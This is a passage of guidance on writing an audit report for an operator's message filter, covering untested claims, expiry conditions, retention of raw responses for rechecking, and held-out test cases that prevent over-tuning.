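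The "not covered" entry matters because readers will otherwise assume that anything the report doesn't mention has passed. It should include claims that nobody outside the company can test. For example, if the operator relies on a platform's statement that its filter never stores messages, the report should attribute that statement to the platform and list it as untested.

The report should also name the changes that would make it out of date, such as a new model name in the responses or an edit to the policy. Some changes will leave no trace, so the report needs an expiry date too. The operator should keep the raw responses and the human labels so that an auditor can recheck a random sample without repeating the whole test. Some of the test cases should stay hidden from the people who adjust the policy and thresholds. Otherwise they may tune the system until it passes those cases, and the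 error bounds will no longer hold for other cases.
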